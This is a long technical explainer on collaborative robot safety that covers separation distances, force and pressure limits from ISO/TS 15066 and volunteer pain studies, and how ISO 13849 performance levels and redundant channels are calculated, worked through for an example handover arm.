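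NIST worked on speed and separation monitoring before ISO/TS 15066 appeared. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, used laser scanners to measure the position and velocity of people and other moving objects. The system used the robot's reported position and velocity to calculate the minimum distance, then sent a stop or restart command. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, likewise describe a function that external observer systems provide, not the robot itself. The reaction time therefore has to include delays from the scanner, tracking software, network and robot controller.

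Researchers have also tried to measure how badly a system fails. *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces* (Marvel, 2013) proposed a metric that covers both safety and productivity. When the regions around the robot and an obstacle overlap, the metric expresses the severity as a percentage of the volume penetrated. The 2026 study of virtual model control instead adds up the seconds the robot spends inside the separation distance. Such scores help compare algorithms, but an integrator could not accept a cell in which the arm regularly keeps moving inside that distance.

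### What the distance costs

According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, robots usually run at a constant speed low enough for the most restrictive collision possible at the workplace. This lengthens every cycle, even when nobody is nearby. The largest reported time savings come from a controller by Scalera and colleagues that continuously resizes the safety zone. It cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a static implementation of ISO/TS 15066 and by up to 26.5% compared with another dynamic method. The tests assumed that the person's position was already known.

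Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, mounted a depth camera at each of two cells in production and recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Software distinguished people working at the cell from those only passing. The team then replayed the recorded movements against each possible protective field, counted the stops it would have caused, and chose the field with the least total cycle time lost to stops and reduced speed.

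In one cell the safety distance shrank from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The formula still applies, so a robot with a smaller field has to run more slowly or brake harder. For example, shrinking the handover arm's 1.19 m distance by the same proportion would limit the arm to about 0.75 m/s. The arm could still produce more per shift if its field no longer reached into a walkway.

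The 9% figure is useful because it comes from a factory, but the evidence for it is weak. Confidentiality agreements kept most of the data unpublished, and the report of the trial doesn't describe a comparison cell that would rule out other causes. The safety argument is more convincing because the camera never controlled the robot, and a safety engineer had to review each proposed field before anyone used it. A tracking error could therefore lead to a poor recommendation but could not disable the installed scanner.

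### Predicting where the person will go

More than half of the 1.19 m comes from the assumption that the person walks straight at the arm. Most people near a robot are doing something else, such as standing still or walking past. A system that measures their movement could let the arm keep running in many of these cases, provided it correctly predicts where they will be during the 0.4 s the arm needs to stop.

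The simplest prediction is that people keep their current velocity. For a worker standing still, this reduces the first term from 0.64 m to zero, which is too optimistic because the worker could step forward. If they accelerate at 4 m/s², they reach 1.6 m/s and cover 0.32 m before the arm has stopped. Allowing for this acceleration still reduces the term by 0.32 m compared with the standard assumption. A hand can accelerate faster than a body, so the reduction should be smaller if the tracker follows only the torso.

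In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue that assuming constant human velocity leads to inaccurate distances and unnecessary halts. Their controller includes the person's acceleration. It calculates how close the person would come during a worst-case stop and uses that distance to constrain the robot's next motion. They tested two versions on a UR10e arm against a standard industrial module, and one version adjusted the robot's speed continuously while keeping it close to its planned path.

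Predicting a person's movements can safely reduce the separation distance only if the prediction covers what the person might do, not just what they usually do. For example, a worker may walk past the bench a thousand times and then turn to catch a falling part. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 makes some allowance for better measurement, with separate calculations for known and unknown directions of approach. Controls, Drives & Automation describes the dynamic distance as intended for the future and notes that it makes the calculation more accurate but also more complex.

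### When the calculated distance is too short

ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling, or people under 14. Someone running at the handover arm at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 s the arm needs to stop. If the scanner detected them at 1.19 m, the arm would still be moving at about 0.3 m/s on contact, even with perfect position measurements. Employers can reduce this risk by laying out main walkways so they don't point straight at the bench and by removing trip hazards.

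Reaching is a more ordinary problem. The example allows 0.20 m for intrusion, which might suit a sensor that detects hands. But a scanner at ankle height detects only legs, and a worker who leans over the bench can put a hand far ahead of them. If the hand is 0.7 m in front of the ankles, the separation distance rises to 1.69 m. Leaning across to take the next part early is one of the hazards in the risk assessment. People can also reach over a light curtain, which can require an allowance of up to 1.2 m, depending on the heights of the curtain and the hazard.

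Occlusion can make the measured distance between robot and person wrong even when the separation formula is correct. If a pallet hides the worker's arm, a camera may place the hand too far from the robot, a weakness that *Safe physical HRI* acknowledges in its own system. A person who steps out from behind the pallet may also be inside the separation distance when the sensor first detects them. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) added a check for hidden areas to NIST's laser tracking. A cautious system treats every hidden area as if someone might be in it, but then the robot may stop because its own arm blocks part of the view. Adding sensors at different angles reduces the hidden area but costs more.

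The stopping time also changes with the load, the speed and how far the arm is extended. If a heavier part raises the handover arm's stopping time from 0.3 s to 0.4 s, the required distance grows from 1.19 m to 1.40 m. According to Pilz, ISO 13855 requires the highest of ten measurements, but measurements taken with an empty gripper would all be too low for an arm carrying a part. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1:2025 requires manufacturers to provide stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, payload and extension. The requirement covers only robots without a safety function that limits stopping time or distance. If a robot has such a function, the integrator can use its limit in the formula.

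Workers may still be tempted to switch off a scanner that stops the arm too often, even when the distances are correct. Bajrami and colleagues found that a large field extends into areas where people pass without intending to approach the robot, and each of them causes a stop and a restart. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* states that lower efficiency reduces people's acceptance of such robots. A new annex in ISO 10218-2:2025, on stations where people load and unload parts by hand, includes guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards.

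Moving the field out of the walkway would remove much of the temptation, but companies are reluctant to do so once a cell is running because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit a third company for their trial. They cite a survey of German integrators in which 66% said that safety data would help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use the data to reassess a cell already in operation. It is therefore better to observe the foot traffic before commissioning, when the field is still easy to change.

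## Limiting the force of contact

The handover arm needs power and force limiting to move while a worker stands at the bench, with separate limits for each part of the body it might touch. Power and force limiting requires several safety functions. Guidance from DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, combines force or torque monitoring, which stops the arm on contact, with speed monitoring, because a stop takes time to take effect. Position monitoring can also keep the arm away from the head and neck.

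### Clamped or pushed away

In transient contact, the robot arm bumps a body part that can move away, such as a forearm, and the force rises and falls within a fraction of a second. In quasi-static contact, the arm traps a body part, such as a hand against the bench, and the force can last. ISO/TS 15066:2016 sets limits for 29 places on the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that the specification allows at least twice as much force and pressure in contacts shorter than 0.5 s, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. For the hand, the limits are 140 N (roughly the weight of 14 kg) for quasi-static contact and 280 N for transient contact.

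Many arms now back off when they sense a contact, which makes it harder to distinguish the two kinds of contact. If the arm traps a hand and releases it within half a second, the hand was clamped but the contact was short. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines the two kinds in one place by whether the body part can move away, and in another by duration as well. They quote a TÜV Austria white paper that counts a contact of up to 0.5 s as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards, so the 280 N limit would apply to the trapped hand. A stricter reading would apply 140 N. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies 280 N to a clamped hand for the first 0.5 s and 140 N after that. This is probably the most sensible reading, because it limits both the initial impact and the clamping force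 that follows.

According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the limits to its Annex M without changing them. That annex is informative in the standard (*Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, 2025), so its numbers are guidance, unlike the separation formula.

### A speed limit from a spring

An integrator can control the force of a collision indirectly, by setting the arm's speed before contact. The model relating speed to force treats the robot as one mass, m_R, the body part as another, m_H, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. The robot arrives at speed v while the body part is at rest. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force on the tissue peaks.

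Momentum is conserved, so the shared speed is m_R × v ÷ (m_R + m_H). The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before, and the difference is

½ × μ × v², where μ = m_R × m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. The missing energy is in the spring, which stores F² ÷ 2k when it pushes back with force F. Setting the two energies equal and solving for speed gives the limit:

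v_max = F_max ÷ √(μ × k)

ISO/TS 15066 takes the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the payload, which for the handover arm is 20 ÷ 2 + 5 = 15 kg. The effective masses of body parts also differ from their actual masses. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a forearm, which weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg instead of 9.8 kg because a standing person's leg cannot recoil.

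For the chest, the 2016 values are 40 kg, 25 N/mm and 280 N. The reduced mass is 15 × 40 ÷ 55 = 10.9 kg, the square root of 10.9 × 25,000 is 522, and 280 ÷ 522 gives 0.54 m/s. The hand counts as 0.6 kg with a stiffness of 75 N/mm:

| Contact with the handover arm | Mass of body part | Force limit | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, pushed away | 40 kg | 280 N | 0.54 m/s |
| Hand, pushed away | 0.6 kg | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
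| Hand, clamped but soon released | infinite | 280 N | 0.26 m/s |
| Hand, clamped, strict reading | infinite | 140 N | 0.13 m/s |

The arm is therefore allowed to hit a free hand at its top speed of 1.0 m/s, with a force of about 208 N. At that speed it would hit the chest with 522 N, so the limit is 0.54 m/s unless something reliably keeps the chest out of the arm's path.

The rows for a clamped hand use an infinite mass because a hand against the bench cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend this assumption but note that ISO/TS 15066 changes only the force limit for clamping, not the mass. An integrator who followed the specification literally would combine the 140 N clamping limit with the hand's 0.6 kg mass and get a speed limit of 0.67 m/s. At that speed, according to the same model, the arm would press a trapped hand with over 700 N, more than five times the force limit.

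In the model, the force on a clamped hand peaks about 22 milliseconds after first contact, so an arm that needs 100 milliseconds to react is still pushing at the peak. A quick stop therefore shortens the clamping but does not reduce the peak force. Handing parts over well above the bench, the design change in the risk assessment, prevents the clamping. The speed limit then depends on contact with the chest instead of a trapped hand, so the arm can move at 0.54 m/s instead of 0.13 m/s.

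Padding the arm also helps because it adds a second, softer spring. A pad as stiff as the hand would halve the combined stiffness and raise the speed limit by about 40%. In the soft-skin experiments, a version of the formula that includes the padding predicted permissible speeds for padded robots more accurately than the original did.

### Is the formula too strict or too lax?

Researchers have criticised the formula as either too permissive or too conservative. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) objects that the half-mass rule lets large robots exceed the force limits. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit severely conservative, because the rule often overestimates the robot's mass.

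Both can be right, since the mass a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. An outstretched arm feels very different when it swings sideways than when it pushes straight along its length. Zanella and colleagues show how to calculate this mass from the arm's dynamics, and the result can be larger or smaller than the half-mass rule gives. The better estimate needs an accurate model of the arm and its current payload, which an integrator may not have.

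The energy-tank paper also objects that the specification treats a collision as fully inelastic, with robot and body moving on together, when real bodies bounce apart to some degree. Zanella and colleagues answer that the derivation doesn't need this assumption, because the force peaks at maximum compression, before any bounce. This answer is convincing, although the derivation still relies on a simple spring.

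Real tissue stiffens as it deforms, so a spring with constant stiffness only approximates it. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, plotted force against deformation for volunteers struck by a pendulum and typically found a soft start followed by a much steeper, nearly straight section. They also report that the stiffness values in ISO/TS 15066 came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them experimentally, so values such as 25 N/mm for the chest and 75 N/mm for the hand are less certain than they look.

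### Why an edge needs its own limit

A force within the limit can still hurt if it acts on a small area. Suppose the arm carries a sheet-metal bracket, and the bracket's edge traps the back of the worker's hand with 100 N, which is below the 140 N limit. If the edge is 1 mm wide and touches 20 mm of skin, the contact area is 0.2 cm² and the average pressure is 500 N/cm². *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) gives a limit of 190 N/cm² for clamping the back of the non-dominant hand, so this edge may press with at most 38 N. In the spring model, that lowers the strict speed limit for a clamped hand from 0.13 m/s to less than 0.04 m/s.

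Rounding the edge or covering it with part of the gripper spreads the force. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area doubles the permissible speed, but this holds only while pressure is the tighter limit. On the back of the hand, the pressure limit of 190 N/cm² over 0.74 cm² equals the force limit of 140 N. For larger areas the force limit is tighter, so the integrator has to check both. Contact with a blade is unacceptable at any calculated speed. Kirschner and colleagues point out that the specification covers only blunt shapes and that its guidance is to avoid sharp contact in every case.

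### Pain experiments on volunteers

DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* recounts that DGUV's research institute drew the earliest limits from the injury literature. Researchers at the University of Mainz then ran the first large experiment, on 100 healthy adults. They slowly pressed a small metal tip against 29 places on each person's body until the pressure began to hurt. These results became the pressure limits for clamping in ISO/TS 15066. Most of the other limits were provisional.

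The Fraunhofer IFF institute in Magdeburg ran three studies between 2015 and 2019, with more than 100 volunteers of working age, to replace the provisional values. For clamping, a supervisor turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the body, while the volunteer held a switch that released the rod at the first slight pain. For impacts, the supervisor released a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg from increasing heights until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow.

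The studies produced about 29,000 results and confirmed that people tolerate more force when contact is brief and less when it is concentrated on a small area. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could make a volunteer lose consciousness. Behrens and Pliske instead estimated the neck muscle's limits from those of the jaw muscle.

The Fraunhofer results differ from the older limits in ways that matter for the handover arm:

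| Place | Clamping pressure, Mainz | Clamping pressure, Fraunhofer | Clamping force, Fraunhofer | Impact force, Fraunhofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 110 N/cm² | 30 N/cm² | 50 N | 70 N |
| Breastbone | 120 N/cm² | 70 N/cm² | 90 N | 110 N |
| Chest muscle | 170 N/cm² | 60 N/cm² | 60 N | 120 N |
| Palm, non-dominant hand | 260 N/cm² | 70 N/cm² | 160 N | 360 N |
| Back of non-dominant hand | 190 N/cm² | 180 N/cm² | 140 N | 250 N |

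The measured forces for the hand are close to or somewhat above the 140 N and 280 N limits in ISO/TS 15066. Those for the chest are less than half the 280 N transient limit. A limit of 110 N at the breastbone would reduce the handover arm's speed limit from 0.54 m/s to about 0.21 m/s. This calculation still uses the old stiffness, and Behrens and Zimmermann warn that testing robots against the new limits with the old stiffness would give incorrect results. Even so, it suggests that the current chest limit is too high.

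The pressures disagree even more, although both teams used the same type of device. The forces they measured were much closer, so differences in how each team measured or processed pressure are a more likely cause than differences in the volunteers' sensitivity. The Fraunhofer control group had only 11 people, which would normally favour the Mainz figures, but Behrens and Pliske do not believe that the Mainz limits represent real pain thresholds. They cite a 2019 South Korean study with results similar to their own. DGUV says that standards committees have the new results and will take them into account in the next revision.

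Even an accurate limit allows some pain. The limits are set at the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt slight pain at or below the limit.

### Pain and injury

A limit based on pain does not show how badly a stronger blow would injure someone. Kirschner and colleagues consider this a flaw, because a risk assessment has to rate the severity of harm. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy, but only the needle causes sharp pain.

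Supporters of pain limits reply that pain comes well before injury. The Fraunhofer studies support this. Supervisors checked each body part for swelling or bleeding after a test, and the insurer never had to settle an injury claim. The forces that caused pain were also much lower than those known to cause severe injuries. Zanella and colleagues add that reliable thresholds for mild injury hardly exist, because most injury data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. A pain limit is therefore a reasonable choice for contacts that may happen often, but an assessor cannot use it to determine whether exceeding it by half would cause a bruise or a fracture.

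Sami Haddadin, a co-author of the Kirschner paper, had earlier studied injury directly. He and other colleagues drove robot arms into the crash-test dummies that carmakers use. When a lightweight arm struck a head that was free to move, at up to 2 m/s, the readings stayed far below the level associated with serious head injury. Clamping was more dangerous. For *On Making Robots Understand Safety* (2012), they dropped weights with differently shaped tips onto pig tissue and classified the damage in medical terms. This linked a robot's mass, speed and shape to an injury without first estimating force or pressure. Kirschner and colleagues favour this approach because a designer can control all three. Unlike the pain studies, however, tests on dead tissue cannot show whether a person would feel pain.

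The choice of volunteers also limits how widely the results apply. Both teams tested adults, and the Fraunhofer doctors excluded anyone whose health might put them at risk or distort the results. The Fraunhofer team aimed for at least 30% blue-collar workers, in case manual work raised the pain threshold, but found no significant difference between them and the other volunteers. The ISO standard covers only working adults, so the lack of data on children does not undermine it. Employers still have to consider separately a worker with thin skin or a healing wrist. The standard's limits also give no basis for using a robot among children or frail people at home.

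### Class I and Class II robots

ISO 10218-1:2025 relaxes some requirements for very weak arms, which it calls Class I. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists three conditions: the moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg, the arm cannot exceed 250 mm/s, and it cannot press with more than 50 N. The arm must meet all three by construction, without relying on a safety function. Every other industrial robot is Class II. The handover arm, with 20 kg of moving mass, would stay in Class II even if a safety function held it to 250 mm/s.

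Manufacturers benefit from Class I because the robot's safety functions need only performance level b, compared with the usual d for Class II. The lower level makes sense if a failure of those functions could do little harm. Ferraro and colleagues note that 50 N is below the Mainz pain limits everywhere on the body. The corresponding pressure of 100 N/cm², which assumes the smallest contact area the standard allows (0.5 cm²), is also below the Mainz limits, but it is above the Fraunhofer limits for 20 of the 29 places, including the palm and the chest. If the next revision adopts the Fraunhofer limits, the case for the 50 N threshold will need to be reconsidered.

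The Class I figure of 50 N also describes a steady push rather than the initial impact. In the spring model, a 10 kg arm without a payload has an effective mass of 5 kg, and at 250 mm/s it would hit a clamped hand with a peak force of about 150 N. That is within the 280 N limit for short contacts but three times the Class I figure.

The integrator of a Class I robot still has to assess the whole application, and Ferraro and colleagues warn that a high-risk application will need safety functions better than level b.

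### Measuring contact at the bench

Because the formula is only an estimate, integrators measure contact in the finished cell. They fix a measuring device where the arm could hit someone and let the arm run into it. A spring in the device imitates the stiffness of the chosen body part, a sensor records force over time, and a pressure-sensitive film can show how the force spreads. They compare the peak force in the first 0.5 s with the transient limit and the force after that with the quasi-static limit. If either exceeds its limit, they slow the arm or change its shape and repeat the measurement.

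Countries tested contact forces differently, so an ISO working group led by Roland Behrens drafted a common method, ISO/PAS 5672:2023. Fraunhofer IFF's *Human-Robot Collaboration* describes it as a standard for testing contact forces and pressures on robots that rely on power and force limiting. ISO 10218-2:2025 also has an informative annex on validating applications that use these robots.

Measurements show that the formula can allow speeds that produce forces above the limit. Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial arms against a device that represented a clamped hand. When the hand was treated as free to move, the formula allowed about 1.25 m/s. The team did not test that speed because they expected a force above 500 N, the most the device could take. With an infinite mass for the hand, the formula allowed 0.28 to 0.40 m/s. At these speeds, all four arms exceeded the 280 N limit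 when the contact was close to the base, with forces from 289 to 427 N. Farther from the base, three of the four stayed below the limit.

For the Franka Emika arm, the only one with a full dynamic model available, a better estimate of the robot's mass raised the permitted speed from 0.40 to 0.55 m/s, which increased the measured force to 413 N close to the base. The half-mass rule had overestimated the mass, and this had partly hidden other errors. Kirschner and colleagues explain that the force also depends on how sensitively an arm detects contact and how quickly it brakes, neither of which is in the formula.

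They also report that the formula mostly overestimated forces on the back. This finding is harder to use because the speeds they list for the back are well below what the formula gives for their stated values. For the Franka arm, the formula gives about 1.0 m/s, but they list 0.63 m/s. At that lower speed, the measured force would naturally be below the limit.

Transient contacts, which push a person away, seem easier to keep within limits. In the soft-skin experiments, which used two collaborative arms and one conventional industrial arm, no transient contact exceeded 280 N at speeds from 0.2 to 0.7 m/s, even though the conventional robot never detected the collision. Whether a hand is free to move or can be trapped against a bench can therefore matter more than the choice of robot.

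Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes of measurement to find a suitable speed for one contact point and one body part. At that rate, three points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and the integrator has to measure again after even a small change to the cell. They propose maps of the force each arm produces at different speeds and positions, measured once in advance. An integrator could read a starting speed from the map and then confirm it with only a few trials at the bench.

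## Making safety functions reliable enough

The separation distances and speed limits for the handover arm protect the worker only if the arm stops or slows when it should. If the contacts of a power switch weld together, the arm will keep moving even if the scanner detects the worker at the right distance. ISO 13849-1 (current edition 2023) gives designers a method for deciding how reliable each safety function must be and for checking that a design meets that requirement. The method counts only dangerous failures, meaning those that prevent the safety function from working. A broken wire that needlessly stops the arm interrupts production but is not dangerous in this sense.

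### Choosing the required level

Designers find the required performance level with a risk graph that asks about severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm. They answer as if the safety function did not exist yet:

| Severity | Exposure | Harm avoidable | Harm hardly avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Rare or short | a | b |
| Minor | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Rare or short | c | d |
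| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

*Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) explains where the boundaries lie. Serious injuries are normally those that do not heal, but ISO guidance recommends the serious branch for anything that keeps a person off work for more than two days, so a broken finger would count. Exposure is frequent if someone reaches into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, whether or not it is always the same person. The worker at the bench takes a part every minute and could get a hand crushed, so the protective stop needs level d or e.

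The choice between them depends on whether the worker could avoid the harm. The 2023 edition lists five factors: the worker's training, the time available to escape, the room to escape, how easily the worker can perceive the danger, and the complexity of the task. The harm counts as hardly avoidable if time, room or perception is rated bad, or if any three factors are rated middling. It counts as avoidable if no factor is rated bad and at most one is rated middling. All other combinations are a matter of judgement.

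An arm moving at 1.0 m/s is at the top of the middling speed band (251 to 1,000 mm/s). If an experienced worker can see the arm and has room to pull back, speed is the only middling rating, and the result is level d. An agency worker in their first week adds a second middling rating, and the assessor has to decide between d and e. But having less than one second to escape is also a bad rating, and the arm covers the last half metre in half a second, so a strict assessor would choose e. The assessor also has to use the speed the arm can physically reach, because a limit set in the control system could fail along with everything else.

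Designers may lower the result by one level if they can document that the hazardous event is unlikely. A clean accident record on similar machines can support this, but the new machine's level must not fall below theirs. Hauke and colleagues point out that the record might be clean because of the level those machines already have.

### What the levels mean

Each level corresponds to a range of average rates of dangerous failure. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, matches these to the safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 61508. The times in the third column follow from the hourly rates:

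| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to failure in nonstop use | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | SIL 3 |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, but IEC 62061, its counterpart for machinery, does not use it. Lundteigen suggests this is because human error would make that level very hard to achieve.

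A protective stop that fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour fails about once a century on average, but 1,000 arms running nonstop, each with such a stop, will have about nine of these failures every year. A failure hurts someone only if a person needs the stop before anyone notices the fault, though at the handover bench that could happen within a minute. Rates this low are very hard to confirm by running the finished cell, so designers calculate them from data on the parts.

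The failure rates of the parts add up along the chain from sensor to motor. Suppose the scanner, the safety controller and the device that cuts motor power each fail at 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Together they fail at 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still level d. A fourth part with the same rate would bring the total to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is level c, even though each part alone is level d. The whole function also cannot have a higher level than its lowest-rated part, whatever the total rate, because that part's design and software have met only the lower requirements.

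The designer's choice of what to include in the safety function therefore matters. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a gate that stops five drives when someone opens it, although only two of them could hurt a person standing there. The designer can define the safety function around those two and leave the other three out of the calculation. But if gravity would pull a robot arm down once the power is off, the designer has to include the brakes, which must also be reliable enough.

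### Architecture, parts, monitoring and common causes

ISO 13849 estimates the failure rate of each part of the chain from four factors. One is the architecture, which it sorts into five categories, unrelated to stop categories 0 to 2. A channel is a set of components that can carry out the function by itself.

| Category | Architecture | After a single fault | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | The function may be lost | b |
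| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | The function may be lost, but this is less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel with regular automatic tests | The function may be lost until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels | The function still works, but some faults stay hidden | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels with very thorough monitoring | The function still works, and hidden faults cannot build up until it fails | e |

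Microprocessors and programmable controllers never count as well-tried components, because they can fail in too many unpredictable ways. Running the same program twice on one processor does not normally create a second channel, because one hardware fault can disable both copies.

The mean time to dangerous failure describes how reliable the components of a channel are. A mean of 3 to 10 years is classed as low, 10 to 30 as medium and 30 to 100 as high. The figure is an average, so a particular device can fail sooner. If the failure rate is constant, about 18% of channels with a mean of 100 years will fail dangerously within their first 20 years.

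For parts that wear out, the mean time to dangerous failure depends on how often they operate. Lundteigen gives the example of a type of contactor, a heavy-duty switch for motor power, of which 10% fail dangerously within two million cycles. Its mean time to dangerous failure is about 55,000 years if it operates once a day, but only 57 years if it operates once a minute for 16 hours a day. When the worker triggers a stop at every handover, this is another reason to leave the motor power on and monitor that the robot stays still, because the contactors then rarely have to switch.

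Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. One such check uses an extra contact mechanically linked to a contactor's main contacts. After each stop, the controller reads this extra contact and prevents the arm from restarting if the main contacts have not opened. Coverage below 60% counts as none, 60% to 90% as low, 90% to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

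Faults must also be detected in time. In category 2, the tests must run at least 100 times as often as people need the function. With one handover a minute, that means a test at least every 0.6 seconds. Alternatively, the system can test the channel at the moment of each stop and, if the channel has failed, halt the arm by another route before it reaches anyone. Level d requires this second route, but up to level c a warning can be enough if the machine has no practical way to reach a safe state.

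Finally, the design needs protection against common causes of failure, such as a voltage surge or overheating that disables both channels at once. Designers score their precautions on a checklist and, according to Keyence's *PL Parameters*, need at least 65 points. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) mentions filters, shielding and external surge protection as possible measures.

### What a second channel adds

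Suppose the protective stop has one channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so the failure rate is

1 ÷ (100 × 8,760) = 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

Level d requires a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁶ per hour, so this channel only reaches level c. Better components would not help, because a designer may claim a mean time to failure of at most 100 years for a channel outside category 4. Lundteigen calculates almost 50,000 years for a door switch and contactor that operate once a day, and even these would count as 100. Hauke and colleagues explain that the cap is meant to keep good components from outweighing a weak architecture. The mean time to failure also does not account for design mistakes.

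Now add an identical second channel that can stop the arm on its own. The stop can still fail in two ways: one channel fails unnoticed and the other fails later, or a common cause disables both. A slightly more cautious version of Lundteigen's formula gives

rate ≈ (1 − DC) × ((1 − β) × λ)² × T + β × λ

Here λ is the failure rate of one channel, DC is the diagnostic coverage, β is the share of failures that affect both channels, and T is the longest time a hidden fault can go undetected. Either channel can fail first, which doubles the first term, but the hidden fault is present for only half of T on average, which cancels the doubling. Lundteigen applies the coverage to both channels, assuming that a detected fault always stops the machine. The version above applies it only to the first failure, because once one channel has failed, the other may be unable to stop the arm even if the monitoring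 detects its fault.

With β at 2% and T at 20 years, the arm's assumed working life, the results are as follows, in units of 10⁻⁷ per hour:

| Design | One channel, then the other | Both at once | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | – | 11.4 | c |
| Two channels, no monitoring | 2.19 | 0.23 | 2.42 | d |
| Two channels, 60% coverage | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.11 | d |
| Two channels, 90% coverage | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.45 | e |
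| Two channels, 99% coverage | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.25 | e |

Adding the second channel provides most of the gain in reliability, and even without monitoring the pair falls within the range for level d. It still does not qualify as category 3, because that category requires fault detection wherever it is reasonably practicable. This requirement is sensible, since one channel could otherwise fail and go unnoticed for years. With 60% diagnostic coverage, the pair can meet both category 3 and level d.

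Raising the coverage from 90% to 99% gains little, because common-cause failures then dominate. If common causes accounted for 10% of failures instead of 2%, the failure rate of the design with 90% coverage would rise to 1.33 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the design would drop back to level d. Two channels that share a power supply and a cable duct may therefore be much less reliable than they look on the diagram.

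Regular inspection also shortens the time a fault can stay hidden. If someone tested both channels fully every year, even the pair without automatic monitoring would fail at only about 0.34 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The standard for electric drives allows one test a year for level d in category 3 if automatic tests would interrupt the work and there is no reasonable technical alternative. Hauke and colleagues still prefer automatic tests, because people skip manual ones when they are busy or badly informed.

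A designer might also want to double only the contactors and keep a single door switch. Lundteigen writes that this arrangement does not fit any of the five categories and uses IEC 62061 for the calculation. Hauke and colleagues would usually split such a chain into subsystems, give each its own category and add their rates. Their approach fits the 2023 edition better because that edition assigns categories to subsystems rather than to the whole chain.

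### Faults that have no failure rate

The calculations so far cover random hardware faults, which occur at unpredictable times in individual components but at a fairly steady rate across many of them. Some of these faults, called soft errors, do no damage to the hardware. A flipped bit in a memory chip is one example. ISO (2026) has added guidance on soft errors to its draft revision of Part 2 of ISO 13849.

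Systematic faults come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacturing or use. For example, a protective distance may be based on stopping times measured with an empty gripper. Every component works and both channels agree, but the arm stops too late whenever it carries a heavy part. Removing the fault requires increasing the distance or slowing the arm; adding a third channel would not help.

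Software faults are systematic too. If both channels run the same program, they share its bugs, which is why Hauke and colleagues see great benefit in diversity, such as building the two channels with different technologies.

Since nobody can calculate a rate for such mistakes, ISO 13849 requires a disciplined way of working to prevent them. The 2023 edition calls for a functional safety plan that sets out who does what, from specification to later modifications. DGUV describes a V-model for software development, in which developers work down from the specification to the code and then back up through tests, checking the results of each phase. Developers can use a shorter version for programs that only connect ready-made, validated blocks. Someone must also test the finished safety function in operation, whatever the category.

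One concrete rule is that safety signals must always have priority over ordinary ones, so a program may never join the two with a logical OR that lets either signal alone permit dangerous motion. At the bench, such a program would let the arm move whenever the planner classified the path as clear, even while the scanner was detecting a person.

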